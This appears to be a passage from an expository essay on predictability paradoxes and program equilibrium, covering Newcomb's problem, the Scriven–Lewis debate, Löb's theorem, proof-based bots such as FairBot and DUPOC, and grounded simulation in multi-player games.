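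Marion's own loop is easy to recognise by comparison, and Turing's theorem doesn't prevent her from doing so. She could reasonably check for repetition, search briefly for a proof, and set a time limit for cases that neither method settles.

### Can someone who copies the forecast escape prediction?

An older dispute about human behaviour depends on how much time a predictor and the person being predicted have. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, calls a person contrapredictive if they want above all to prove a predictor wrong. Such a person values surprising the predictor more than the difference between their best and worst options, so even the worst option is worth taking if it is the unexpected one.

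An agent can try to avoid prediction by choosing at random, but with *n* options the predictor still has a one in *n* chance of being right. Scriven's agent does better by replicating the forecast. He knows what information the predictor has about him, so before he acts he works out which option it implies he will choose, and then he chooses a different one. Scriven infers that the information implies either a false prediction or none at all. He thinks this holds however much the predictor learns, and that a computer could be contrapredictive just as a person could.

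An onlooker who knows the predictor's forecast could predict that an agent with two options will do the opposite, provided that the agent isn't also trying to defy the onlooker. Scriven notes that an agent with n options can prove at most n − 1 predictors wrong. Newcomb's problem has two options, so Marion could defy only one predictor.

Scriven also considers what amounts to a fallback rule, in which the agent takes the option he likes best if the predictor can't reach a forecast. Scriven says the agent may do this, but the predictor's information can't include the fact that he definitely will. Otherwise the predictor could forecast his choice, and he would then do something else. For Scriven's agent, a fallback that others know about therefore defeats its purpose. Marion, by contrast, gets the million only if the predictor can foresee her fallback.

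In their 1966 reply, *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson argue that Scriven relies on a hidden assumption, which they call the Compatibility Premise. He assumes that the predictor and the agent, whom they call the avoider, can both have enough time for their calculations. The predictor's failure is interesting only if he has had enough time to finish his calculation, and the avoider can be sure of defying the forecast only if he has had enough time to duplicate that calculation. But how much calculation each needs to do depends on how much the other does.

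This can fail when the predictor and the avoider try to simulate each other. Let the predictor have *p* steps and the avoider *a* steps. The predictor needs *p* > *a* if he has to simulate everything the avoider does and then record a forecast, while the avoider needs *a* > *p* if he has to simulate everything the predictor does and then act. Both conditions can't hold. If only the predictor finishes, his forecast is right. If he doesn't finish, he has to guess, and an avoider who has finished can reproduce the guess and act against it. If neither finishes, both have to guess.

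Lewis and Richardson think the premise is easy to miss because "both can do enough calculation" has two meanings. Against any avoider, some predictor could do enough, and against any predictor, some avoider could. It doesn't follow that a predictor and an avoider could both do enough against each other. They grant Scriven that every predictor has some avoider he can't predict, but not the stronger claim that some avoider defeats every predictor. Turing's argument has the same limit, because an agent that outruns one predictor and defies it may still be easy for a slower, more thorough one to predict.

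Lewis and Richardson reply that if the avoider can take as long as he needs, so can the predictor. If either finished, the other could eventually finish too, and the Compatibility Premise would be true. If the premise is false, neither ever stops calculating, and Lewis and Richardson deny that endless calculation is possible even in principle. They don't prove the premise false for every method of prediction. They argue partly that Scriven's conclusion is itself a good reason to reject the premise, which wouldn't persuade Scriven. The simulation example is stronger evidence for their view.

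### Is the halting problem behind the paradox?

Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers revived the dispute in 2010 with a version that doesn't depend on who computes faster. Takács illustrates it in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will* with a box that has a red and a blue lamp. At 11:59, a supercomputer that knows all the laws of nature and the state of the world must press a button to predict which lamp will be lit at noon. A simple circuit detects the button and lights the other lamp. Unlimited computing power doesn't help, because the circuit doesn't need to copy any calculation and has a minute to respond.

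According to Takács, Rummens and Cuypers think the paradox needs three conditions. The predictor must be part of the world it predicts, the predicted system must learn the forecast, and that system must act against it. An observer outside the world could predict the lamp correctly, since the lamp would never react to that observer's forecast. Their version has no fixed point, but it also involves no endless reasoning, because the process ends once the button is pressed and the other lamp comes on.

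Victor Gijsbers, whose 2023 paper Takács defends, argues that the paradox arises even if the predictor is outside the physical world and never discloses the forecast. On his view, it has the same structure as Turing's proof. If the predicted system can run the procedure that produces the forecast, it can then do the opposite, so any predictor who uses that procedure will fail. Gijsbers concludes that perfect knowledge of deterministic laws doesn't imply that everything is predictable.

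In *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, Rummens (2022) accepts that Gijsbers's example is technically correct but denies that undecidability underlies every case of the paradox, because some clear cases are fully decidable. Syrakos (2023), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, adds that the halting problem concerns what a process will do over unlimited time, whereas the paradox concerns an event at a known time. One can always find out what a program will do in a trillion steps by running it for that many steps.

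Rummens and Syrakos seem right about the lamps, where a person who reads the circuit diagram can see the whole outcome. Gijsbers's diagnosis fits better when the system has to produce the forecast for itself and has no deadline. Marion can be in either position. If she has until noon to choose a box, her problem is that she is short of time. If she has forever, she may be in an endless loop, though a short proof can show that it is endless.

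### What would "identical predictive power" mean?

Slimepriestess assumes that Marion and the predictor have "identical predictive power" and concludes that Marion's circle is endless. If that means both have the same finite number of steps, Lewis and Richardson's argument undermines the assumption. When each simulates the other, both run out of steps before finishing. The result then depends on what each does next. Marion takes only box B, but the predictor also needs a default.

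| Steps available | What happens | Marion gets |
|---|---|---|
| Enough for the predictor to finish | It sees Marion run out of steps and take only box B, so it fills the box | $1,000,000 |
| The same for both | Neither finishes, and Marion takes only box B | $1,000,000 if the predictor fills box B by default, otherwise $0 |
| Enough for Marion to finish | She sees the predictor run out of steps and follow its default | $1,001,000 if the default is to fill box B, otherwise $0 |

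The last row shows that more calculation can leave her worse off. If she sees the predictor give up and leave box B empty, she still follows her inner procedure, takes only box B, and gets nothing. Her fallback reliably wins her the million only if the predictor can calculate for longer than she can.

If "identical predictive power" means that Marion and the predictor can both calculate without limit, the circle is endless. But then the predictor never finishes its forecast or decides whether to fill box B, so Marion would have no boxes to choose between.

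Marion and the predictor could also be equally good at reasoning about each other's programs without running them. Both could then prove that her inner procedure alone never ends and read her fallback rule, and the predictor could fill box B based on that rule. Neither would need to reason for longer than the other, as long as Marion didn't put the predictor's conclusion back into her inner procedure.

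## What happens when the fallback follows a failed search for a proof?

An agent that can read another program's code may be able to prove what the program will do without running it. Its inner procedure can then be a search for a proof that the program will act in a certain way. If the agent finds a proof, it responds to that act. If it finds none, it performs its designated act as a fallback. This differs from the detector that fires when it finds a proof of looping.

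Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, study a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with it and otherwise defects. FairBot handles simple opponents well. DefectBot always defects, so FairBot finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates, and it defects too. CooperateBot always cooperates, so FairBot finds a short proof and cooperates.

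Two FairBots cooperate with each other, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. To prove that the other program cooperates, each FairBot seems to need a proof that the other will find a proof that it cooperates, and so on without end. If it did need this, the proof would not fit into any finite text, so both searches would fail and both programs would defect. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, put a version of this question to around 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, and about 95 percent of them predicted defection.

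### Löb's theorem

Peano Arithmetic (PA) is a standard set of axioms about whole numbers. A proof in PA is a finite text in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a program can check it. We can code programs and proofs as numbers, so PA can express claims about what a program does or whether a proof exists. We write □A for the claim that A has a proof in PA.

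Assume that PA is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. Then "if A has a proof in PA, A is true", written □A → A, holds for every claim A. But PA does not prove □A → A for every A. By Löb's theorem, PA proves □A → A only if it proves A.

The argument starts from a claim A for which PA proves □A → A. A standard construction gives a self-referential sentence L, which PA proves is equivalent to "if L has a proof, then A".

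1. Suppose L has a proof. PA can check that proof, so "L has a proof" has a proof too. A follows from these two together, so A has a proof. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □L → □A.
2. PA proves □A → A by assumption, so it also proves □L → A.
3. But □L → A is just what L amounts to, so PA has proved L.
4. Since L has a proof, PA proves □L. Step 2 then gives A.

Löb's theorem is useful for claims that would come true if somebody proved them. Critch and colleagues cite the logician Raymond Smullyan's story about a cure that works only if the patient believes in it. Smullyan uses the theorem to argue that the cure must work. Similarly, if PA can prove that a proof of A would make A true, then PA can prove A.

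The theorem also limits what PA can prove about failed searches. If A is a contradiction such as 0 = 1, then □A → A amounts to the claim that PA is consistent, so PA can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that this is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Because an inconsistent system proves everything, proving that even one claim has no proof in PA would also prove that PA is consistent. PA, if consistent, can therefore never prove that a claim has no proof in PA.

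### Why two FairBots cooperate

Let A be the claim that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the claim that the second cooperates with the first.

1. The first FairBot cooperates if B has a proof. PA can read this off the code, so it proves □B → A. For the same reason it proves □A → B.
2. A proof of "A and B" contains a proof of each half, so PA proves that □(A and B) implies both □A and □B.
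3. Putting these together, PA proves □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".

Both searches therefore succeed, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 2. Barasz and his co-authors credit the result to Vladimir Slepnev.

Mutual defection would also be consistent with the two programs, but no similar argument leads to it. A FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program cooperates and defects only if it finds none, and PA can't prove that no such proof exists. Two programs that simply copied each other could both cooperate or both defect, whereas the proof search leads to cooperation.

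If PA is sound, FairBot never gets the sucker's payoff of 0, because it cooperates only after proving that its opponent does. It is also less fragile than Tennenholtz's program, which defects against a copy with a few extra spaces. Two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages, and in many cases even if they search for proofs in different formal systems.

However, a real program that followed FairBot's rule might never act. PA has infinitely many proofs, so if none of them is the one FairBot is searching for, an unlimited search never ends and FairBot never defects. Barasz and colleagues avoid this by treating their agents as formulas of arithmetic. An agent cooperates if its formula is true and defects if the formula is false, whether or not anyone could find out which. A program that has to act needs a limit on its search.

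### DUPOC and CUPOD

Critch, Dennis and Russell analyse two programs that search only proofs of up to *k* characters. DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation") cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, and otherwise defects. Oesterheld points out that this program was first published as FairBot. CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection") defects if it finds a proof that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates.

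The size of the limit can change the result. With a limit of ten characters, CUPOD can't prove even that DefectBot defects, so it cooperates and gets 0. With a limit of a billion, it finds the proof and defects.

When the limit is large, two CUPODs defect against each other and two DUPOCs cooperate. Most people would guess that CUPOD is the better partner, since it cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect.

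| Program | Designated act | Two copies, limit too small for any proof | Two copies, large limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUPOC | Defect | Both defect and get 1 | Both cooperate and get 2 |
| CUPOD | Cooperate | Both cooperate and get 2 | Both defect and get 1 |

The last column depends on a version of Löb's theorem that accounts for proof length, which *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) introduced. It applies to claims about the limit *k*, such as "DUPOC with limit *k* cooperates with its copy". If the proof system can show that, for every *k* above some number, a proof of the claim in at most *k* characters would make the claim true, then for every large enough *k* the claim is true and has a proof of at most *k* characters. The proof fits because one general argument of fixed length covers all large values of *k*, and applying it to a particular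 value adds little more than the digits of *k*.

DUPOC meets the condition because it cooperates if it finds a proof that it cooperates with its copy, and it finds such a proof whenever one fits within the limit. CUPOD meets the condition for defection, because it likewise finds any proof within the limit that it defects against its copy, and then defects. Both searches succeed, so neither program performs its designated act.

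Programs that simulate each other up to a step limit cooperate only if cooperation is their designated act. The advice is different for programs that search for proofs. A designer who wants these programs to cooperate should make cooperation the thing they try to prove. Defection can then be the designated act, which protects them against opponents about whom they can prove nothing.

In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to confirm that DUPOC cooperates with itself. They show that a large enough limit exists but don't calculate it. The search could also take too long. Critch, Dennis and Russell describe a search that goes through all possible texts in alphabetical order, so its running time grows exponentially with the length of the proof. They reply that the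 order of the search doesn't affect the result. If both programs try the known proof of their cooperation first, they finish in a fraction of a second, but somebody must have found that proof beforehand.

A search can also succeed when its designer would want it to fail. DIMCID, another of their programs, defects if it proves that its own cooperation would imply its opponent's defection, and otherwise cooperates. Critch and his co-authors expected it to cooperate with CooperateBot, but Duclaux and colleagues prove that, with a large enough limit, it defects against every opponent. In logic, an "if … then" claim counts as true whenever its first part is false. A proof that DIMCID defects would therefore also prove that its cooperation implies anything, including the opponent's defection, and on finding that proof DIMCID would defect. So DIMCID defects if there is a proof that it defects, and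 by Löb's theorem such a proof exists, whatever the opponent does.

The agent in Demski and Garrabrant's survey that chooses between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar bill can fail in the same way. Suppose it looks for a proof that taking the five leads to $5 and taking the ten leads to nothing. If it finds one, it takes the five; otherwise it performs its designated act, taking the ten. If the proof existed, the agent would take the five and get $5, and the claim about the ten would hold only because the agent didn't take the ten. The whole claim is therefore true if it can be proved, so with a large enough search limit the agent finds the proof and takes the five, even though its designated act was the right one.

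### When one search depends on the failure of another

If DUPOC plays CUPOD, neither program's success would bring about the thing it proves. DUPOC wants a proof that CUPOD cooperates, but CUPOD cooperates only if its own search fails. CUPOD wants a proof that DUPOC defects, and DUPOC defects only if its own search fails. There are four possibilities:

| DUPOC's search | CUPOD's search | Result | Compatible with sound proofs? |
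|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | DUPOC cooperates, CUPOD defects | No, because DUPOC has proved something false |
| Succeeds | Fails | Both cooperate | Yes |
| Fails | Succeeds | Both defect | Yes |
| Fails | Fails | DUPOC defects, CUPOD cooperates | Yes |

Without a limit on the searches, only the last row is possible. For either search to succeed, PA would have to prove that some claim has no proof in PA, and it can't. So both searches fail and both programs perform their designated acts, which gives DUPOC 3 and CUPOD 0.

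A limit on proof length complicates the argument. PA can go through every text of up to *k* characters and prove that none of them proves a given claim, but that proof may itself be too long for a search with limit *k* to find. Critch and his co-authors conjectured that DUPOC still defects and CUPOD still cooperates, but left this as an open problem. They would have liked to argue that the two programs must do opposite things because they are mirror images. But the proof system might not treat the letters C and D alike, and a proof about one act might be longer than the corresponding proof about the other.

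Duclaux and colleagues closed this gap with a symmetrical proof system. It has one symbol for cooperating and one for defecting, and an axiom that one of them stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. Exchanging the two symbols throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The exchange also turns the claim DUPOC tries to prove into the claim CUPOD tries to prove, so either both searches succeed or both fail. The table shows that they can't both succeed, so both fail. DUPOC therefore defects and CUPOD cooperates, for every limit. This agrees with the calculation for unlimited searches and confirms the conjecture for that proof system, though an asymmetrical system could conceivably give another result.

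A program that must prove that another program's proof search fails can sometimes do so in a stronger proof system. FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2, although it could defect and get 3. Barasz et al. designed PrudentBot to get the 3. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and, using the stronger system, that the opponent defects against DefectBot. CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot.

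FairBot should pass that test, because it defects against DefectBot. But it defects only because its search for a proof fails, and PA can't prove that the search fails. PrudentBot therefore runs the second test in PA+1, which is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so if it also proved that DefectBot cooperates, it would be inconsistent, contradicting the new axiom. This lets PA+1 prove that FairBot finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates, and so defects. Once FairBot passes, Löb's theorem gives mutual cooperation as before, and two PrudentBots cooperate in the same way.

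With limited searches, the corresponding remedy is a larger limit, but nobody knows how much larger it has to be. Duclaux and colleagues use a program called AntiBot to show that the same limit isn't always enough. AntiBot looks for a proof of at most *k* characters that it defects against its own copy, and it cooperates if it finds one. A sound system has no such proof, since finding it would make AntiBot cooperate and the proof would be false. AntiBot's search therefore fails and it defects, but no proof of up to *k* characters can establish that it defects.

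They trace such cases to an unsolved problem about how long a proof must be for a proof system to show that none of its proofs of up to *n* symbols ends in a contradiction. The shortest such proof has at least as many symbols as some fixed positive power of *n*, but it is unknown whether about *n* symbols are enough. The behaviour of PrudentBot with a limit on proof length depends on this. Two copies cooperate if the proof that each needs about the other's failed search fits within the limit, and otherwise defect.

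### Marion and a predictor who both look for proofs

Multicore, a commenter on Slimepriestess's post, suggested applying this framework to Newcomb's problem. Marion takes both boxes if she finds a proof that box B is full, and otherwise takes only box B. The predictor fills box B if it finds a proof that she will take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. Multicore thought that neither would find a proof, so Marion would take only box B and find it empty, but admitted not understanding the mathematics very well. The calculations in the rest of this example are our own.

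In the first case, both search for a proof in PA without limit. Treating them as formulas, as Barasz and his co-authors do, means that an endless search counts as a failed one.

1. Marion takes only box B exactly when "box B is full" has no proof.
2. The predictor therefore needs PA to prove that "box B is full" has no proof. PA can't prove that about any claim, so the predictor's search fails and it leaves box B empty.
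3. "Box B is full" is now false. PA is sound and doesn't prove it, so Marion's search fails too.
4. Marion takes only box B and gets $0.

Multicore was right, and this is the worst of the four outcomes in the payoff table. The predictor has also misjudged Marion, because she took one box and it had prepared for two. If she had taken box B without searching first, the predictor could have proved in a few lines that she would, and she would have had the million. Her designated act is the right one, but she misses the million because she performs it only after a failed search, and the predictor can't prove that the search will fail.

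Löb's theorem doesn't help her the way it helps two FairBots, because a proof that box B is full would make her take both boxes, which makes the predictor leave it empty. Suppose we reverse her rule, so that she takes only box B if she proves that it is full, and both boxes otherwise. A proof that the box is full would then make her take one box, and a proof that she takes one box would make the predictor fill it. Two FairBots depend on each other's proofs in the same way, so both searches succeed and she gets $1,000,000, even though her designated act is now to take both boxes. However, she will leave $1,000 behind if she meets a careless predictor who fills box B for everybody.

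Multicore suggested a different repair, in which Marion keeps her original rule and searches in PA while the predictor searches in PA+1. PA+1 can show that FairBot's search fails against DefectBot, so it might seem able to show that Marion's search fails too. To test this, suppose the predictor finds a proof in PA+1 that Marion takes only box B.

1. The predictor fills box B.
2. Its successful search is a finite calculation. Marion has its code, and PA can prove the result of any finite calculation by writing it out line by line. So PA proves that the predictor's search succeeds, and therefore that box B is full.
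3. Marion's search has no limit, so she finds this proof and takes both boxes.
4. The predictor has proved something false, so PA+1 is unsound.

So if PA+1 is sound, the predictor never finds its proof, Box B stays empty, and Marion again gets $0. The argument doesn't depend on the extra axiom, so no other sound system would help, however strong. Marion can confirm that the predictor has found a proof without accepting its axioms, because she only has to check the text against the system's rules. The stronger system therefore doesn't leave her unable to predict the predictor, as Multicore thought it would. PA+1 works for PrudentBot because FairBot's failure against DefectBot doesn't depend on what PrudentBot proves, whereas Marion's failure lasts only as long as the predictor fails too.

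A limit on Marion's search does help. Let her look only at proofs of up to *k* characters, and let both parties use PA.

1. Suppose Marion found a proof that box B is full. The box would be full, so the predictor would have proved that she takes only box B, and yet she would take both. A sound system doesn't allow this, so her search fails and she takes only box B.
2. PA can prove that her search fails by going through every text of up to *k* characters and showing that none of them proves that box B is full.
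3. If the predictor's limit is large enough for that proof, it finds the proof or a shorter one, and fills box B.
4. Marion gets $1,000,000.

PA now proves that box B is full, but every such proof is longer than *k* characters, so Marion doesn't find one. The limit works because it stops her from checking the predictor's success, which weaker axioms could not do.

The predictor may need a far higher length limit than Marion's if it checks the texts one by one. With an alphabet of 100 characters, there are more than 10^2000 texts of up to 1,000 characters. A proof that avoids checking every text might be far shorter, and it certainly is if Marion's limit is tiny. For example, no proof that box B is full fits in ten characters, because the claim alone is longer than that, and the predictor can show this in a few lines. If both have the same large limit of *k* characters, the predictor needs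 a proof of at most *k* characters that a search through *k* characters fails. Such a proof would come close to solving the open problem about consistency, so nobody yet knows whether Marion gets the million or nothing.

When Marion used her original rule against a predictor that searched for proofs, she took only box B in every version. Her payoff depended on whether the predictor could prove that she would.

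### What does "no proof found" show?

A failed search through all proofs of up to *k* characters shows that the claim has no proof that short in that system, but it doesn't show that the agent was in a loop. DUPOC fails to prove that DefectBot cooperates because the claim is false, and the encounter isn't circular. CUPOD with a limit of ten characters fails to prove that DefectBot defects, although that claim is true and easy to prove, because the proof is longer than ten characters. A search can also succeed on a circular problem. Two FairBots depend entirely on each other, and both find their proofs.

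Failing to prove a claim doesn't prove its opposite. In the unlimited version of Marion's problem, box B is empty, but PA can prove neither that it is empty nor that it is full. We can conclude that it is empty only because we assume that PA is sound, and PA can't prove its own soundness.

A failed search can therefore be a reason to stop, because the agent has used up its allowance, but the agent doesn't learn why the search failed. If Marion wants to know whether her reasoning was circular, she has to look for a separate proof. Otherwise, her designated act has to be one she would accept whether the claim was false, true but too long to prove, or unprovable. DUPOC's designated act meets this requirement better than CUPOD's. Against a defector whose code is too tangled to analyse, DUPOC defects and gets 1, while CUPOD cooperates and gets 0. The drawback is that DUPOC also defects against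 programs that would have cooperated but whose code it can't follow.

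## Can chance end the loop, so that nobody has to detect it?

An agent that searches for proofs has to understand the other program's code. Running the code is easier, and as Cooper and colleagues note, it works even on a program such as a large neural network, about which it may be impossible to prove anything useful. But two programs that simply run each other never finish. Oesterheld's remedy, grounded simulation, lets chance end the chain, so neither program has to detect the loop.

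His program for the Prisoner's Dilemma is a grounded version of FairBot. It uses a small probability epsilon (ε), such as 0.01, and has two steps:

1. With probability ε, cooperate at once.
2. Otherwise, run the opponent's program against this one, and copy the act it returns.

When two copies meet, the first will probably run the second, which will probably run the first again, and so on. Each run has the same chance ε of being the last, so the chance that the chain continues past *n* runs is (1 − ε)^*n*, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. The last run returns "cooperate", and each earlier run copies the answer of the run after it, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. The average chain has 1/ε runs, counting the first. With ε = 0.01, that makes 100 runs, 99 of them simulations.

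We can reach the same result without following the chain. Let *x* be the probability that the program cooperates with its copy. It cooperates at once with probability ε and otherwise does what the copy does, so *x* = ε + (1 − ε)*x*. If ε is above zero, however small, the only solution is *x* = 1, which means mutual cooperation. If ε is zero, the program is a plain copier and the equation reduces to *x* = *x*, which is true of any probability. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are therefore both consistent for two plain copiers.

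The immediate act is this rule's designated act, and it determines the outcome even though each program performs it directly only once in 100 times. If step 1 is changed to "defect", the equation becomes *x* = (1 − ε)*x*, whose only solution is zero, so both programs defect and get 1 each. A designer who wants cooperation therefore has to make it the immediate act. The proof-based FairBot, by contrast, cooperates with its copy even though its designated act is defection.

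If one program's immediate act is to cooperate and the other's is to defect, the result depends on which one happens to end the chain. With ε = 0.01 for both, the first cooperates about 50.3 percent of the time and the second about 49.7 percent, and each player gets about 1.5 on average. The more generous player did worse when the two programs had step limits and opposite defaults, getting 0 while the other got 3.

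### Does it pay to submit something else?

Suppose player 1 submits the grounded FairBot and player 2 submits a program that cooperates against it with probability *q*. The simulated program has the same code and input as the real one, so it can't detect the simulation and also cooperates with probability *q*. Player 1's program therefore cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*q*.

With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, player 2 gets 1, plus 2 if player 1 cooperates, minus 1 if she cooperates herself. On average, this comes to

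1 + 2[ε + (1 − ε)*q*] − *q* = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)*q*.

If ε is below 1/2, her payoff rises with *q*, so she does best by always cooperating, which earns her 2. If ε is exactly 1/2, she gets 2 whatever she does. If ε is above 1/2, she does best by always defecting. Two grounded FairBots are therefore in equilibrium when ε is at most 1/2. This limit depends on the payoffs. In Oesterheld's note on compatibility, the payoffs are 4, 3, 1 and 0. Mutual cooperation is worth more there, and the limit is 2/3.

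A small ε also protects the player who submits the program. Against a program that always defects, the grounded FairBot gets 0 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, so it loses only 0.01 on average when ε = 0.01.

But a small ε makes the chains long, and some programs limit how long they simulate. *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a forum post, describes BudgetBot, which simulates its opponent for up to one second, copies the result if there is one, and otherwise defects. Suppose one second is enough for 100 runs of the grounded FairBot. With ε = 0.01, the chance that none of them ends the chain is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, and BudgetBot defects that often against a program that would have cooperated. With ε = 0.1, this happens less than once in 30,000 games, but the average loss to a program that always defects is ten times as large.

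The long chains also look wasteful. In the podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Filan raised this with Oesterheld, noting that a proof-based program's running time doesn't grow as ε shrinks. Oesterheld largely agreed. He suggested that a compiler, the software that turns code into something a machine can run, could detect before running anything that the two programs will only call each other until one of them stops. It could then draw the length of the chain at random and skip the calls. For two grounded FairBots, even the random draw is unnecessary, because copying "cooperate" any number of times gives "cooperate".

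Filan was also unhappy that the program, like the proof-based FairBot, cooperates with CooperateBot instead of exploiting it. Oesterheld was less sure that this is a mistake when whoever submitted the opponent has thought about the game. Such a player might choose at random from a series of programs. The first always cooperates, the second cooperates only if its opponent would cooperate with the first, the third only if its opponent would cooperate with the second, and so on. A program that meets the first may be inside a simulation run by the second, which gives it a reason to cooperate. This scheme also uses chance to end the regress, but here the players randomise when they choose which program to submit. Filan's objection still applies to an agent that mostly meets things nobody designed to play games with it.

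### A repeated game inside one game

Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, a well-known strategy for playing the Prisoner's Dilemma many times against the same opponent. Tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The last run in a chain of simulations corresponds to the first round, because it acts without having seen a move by its opponent. The run that called it corresponds to the second round, and the real program plays the final round.

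The payoffs also correspond. Against a constant defector, tit for tat loses 1 in the first round and nothing afterwards. If the repeated game has a chance ε of ending after each round, it lasts 1/ε rounds on average, so a total loss of 1 works out to ε per round. The grounded FairBot also loses ε on average in its single game.

Oesterheld turns this into a general method for two-player games. The designer chooses an opening act and a policy (a rule for responding to the opponent's last act). With probability ε the program performs the opening act, and otherwise it simulates the opponent and applies the policy to the result. He proves that the program inherits properties of the strategy defined by that act and policy, such as how far an opponent's payoff can exceed its own.

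The recipe covers only strategies that depend on the opponent's last move alone. For example, it can't express "win-stay, lose-switch", in which a player repeats her own last move if the opponent cooperated and changes it if the opponent defected. That strategy also depends on the player's own last move, which the program would have to run a second simulation to determine.

### Why a second simulation is a problem

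Suppose a program acts at once with probability ε and otherwise runs *m* independent simulations. Each run then sets off *m*(1 − ε) further runs on average. If this average is greater than 1, the number of runs tends to grow, and there is some chance that the process never ends. With one simulation, the average is 1 − ε, which can't exceed 1, so the problem never arises. With two, as when three players each simulate both of the others, the average is 2(1 − ε), which exceeds 1 if ε is less than 1/2.

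With two simulations, the chance *h* that the process ends satisfies *h* = ε + (1 − ε)*h*², because either the program acts at once, with probability ε, or both simulations have to end. The solutions are 1 and ε/(1 − ε), and Cooper and colleagues show that the smaller one applies. They calculate the chance that the process stops at once, within one level, within two, and so on. This chance starts at ε and never exceeds ε/(1 − ε) when ε is below 1/2. The process has a one in nine chance of ever finishing when ε = 0.1, and about one in 99 when ε = 0.01. When ε is exactly 1/2, the process is certain to end, but its expected running time is infinite.

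Raising ε to 1/2 leaves the programs with little power to deter defection. In a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma from the same paper, each player who cooperates gives 1 to everyone, herself included, and each player who defects keeps 2. Suppose each program simulates both of the others and defects if either simulation defects. A player who always defects gains 1, but each of the others then defects with probability 1 − ε, which lowers her expected payoff by 2(1 − ε) in total. This deters her only if ε is at most 1/2, but the programs are sure to halt only if ε is at least 1/2. Only ε = 1/2 meets both conditions, and at that value the expected running time is infinite.

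Simulating only one of the others, chosen at random, and copying what it does takes less computation. If player 1 defects with probability *q*, each of the others then defects with probability (1 − ε)*q*/(1 + ε), partly because they simulate player 1 and partly because they simulate each other. Player 1 gains *q* and loses 2(1 − ε)*q*/(1 + ε), so she has no net gain from defecting as long as ε is at most 1/3.

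This works because defection punishes everybody, so nobody has to know who defected first. Cooper and colleagues give another three-player game in which player 1 does need to know. Players 2 and 3 can each give 3 to everyone or keep 8 for themselves, so a player who keeps the 8 is better off by 5. Player 1 can take 3 from one of them and give it to the other. Player 2 ends up worse off for defecting only if player 1 takes 3 from him and he loses another 3 because player 3 also defects. Suppose player 1 runs one simulation and sees player 2 defect. He may have defected first, or he may be punishing player 3 for an earlier defection. If player 1 guesses wrong, she gives 3 to the player who defected first.

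### Choosing the depth first

Cooper and colleagues get round the problem by having the program decide how deep the simulations will go before it starts any. Each program receives a long list of random numbers between 0 and 1, and then proceeds as follows:

1. It counts the numbers that come before the first one smaller than ε. Call this count *T*.
2. If *T* is zero, it acts at once.
3. Otherwise it simulates all the programs, itself included, once for each of the *T* earlier time steps. It does this by handing them its own list with between one and *T* numbers removed from the front.
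4. It applies its policy to the whole record of simulated acts.

A simulated program with a shortened list reaches the small number sooner, so its *T* is lower, and the programs it simulates have a lower *T* still. The simulations can never nest deeper than the original *T*, so the process is certain to end however many players there are. The record also shows who defected first.

The number of runs still grows fast, reaching 4^10, or more than a million, with three players and *T* = 10. But nearly all of these are repeats. Each time step has only three distinct simulations, so a program that stores its results needs only 31 runs. Storing results also makes the expected running time finite for small values of ε, where it would otherwise be infinite. The expected time then grows only as a fixed power of 1/ε, provided that the policies themselves are quick to compute.

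The payoffs that the programs can achieve depend on whether they all read the same random list. Cooper and colleagues prove that programs sharing a list can sustain almost any outcome that Tennenholtz's text-comparing programs can. Some equilibrium yields each combination of average payoffs that the players could produce together, provided each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on her. A program may also have private random numbers, but if it consults them while being simulated, it returns a special symbol instead of an act, and the other programs' policies can punish that.

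If each program has its own list, the result still holds for games in which every player's payoff is a sum of contributions, one from each player's act. Examples are the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the game with the transfers, in which the three players can sustain full cooperation if ε is below 1/6.

It fails for a game in which three pirates divide 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, they get 10 each. If pirate 1 defects, she gets 14, unless both of the others hire a lawyer to enforce an even split, which leaves everyone with 9 after fees. If only one of them hires a lawyer, or if they defect in return, pirate 1 still gets 14.

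With separate lists, pirates 2 and 3 can't coordinate. Suppose pirate 1's program defects with probability 3/4, using a number far enough down its list that every simulation with that list makes the same choice. Each of the others then sees her defect with probability at most 3/4, independently of what the other sees and of what she really does. Both hire lawyers only 9/16 of the time, sometimes when she has cooperated. She gets 10.75 on average, more than the 10 she gets by cooperating. If they respond by defecting instead, she gets about 10.66.

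Cooper and colleagues prove that, without shared randomness, no programs that use each other's code only by running it can sustain full cooperation in this game. The proof assumes that the programs don't respond to an unwanted result by running forever. Each such program has in effect a random depth, and it can detect only deviations that happen at lower depths than its own. Suppose pirate 1 defects whenever her depth is at least *t*, the highest level she reaches at least three-quarters of the time. To deter her, pirate 2 has to reach level *t* + 1 at least three-quarters of the time. But then he could defect at that level and above, and to deter him pirate 1 would have to reach *t* + 2 just as often, which she doesn't, because *t* is the highest level she reaches that often.

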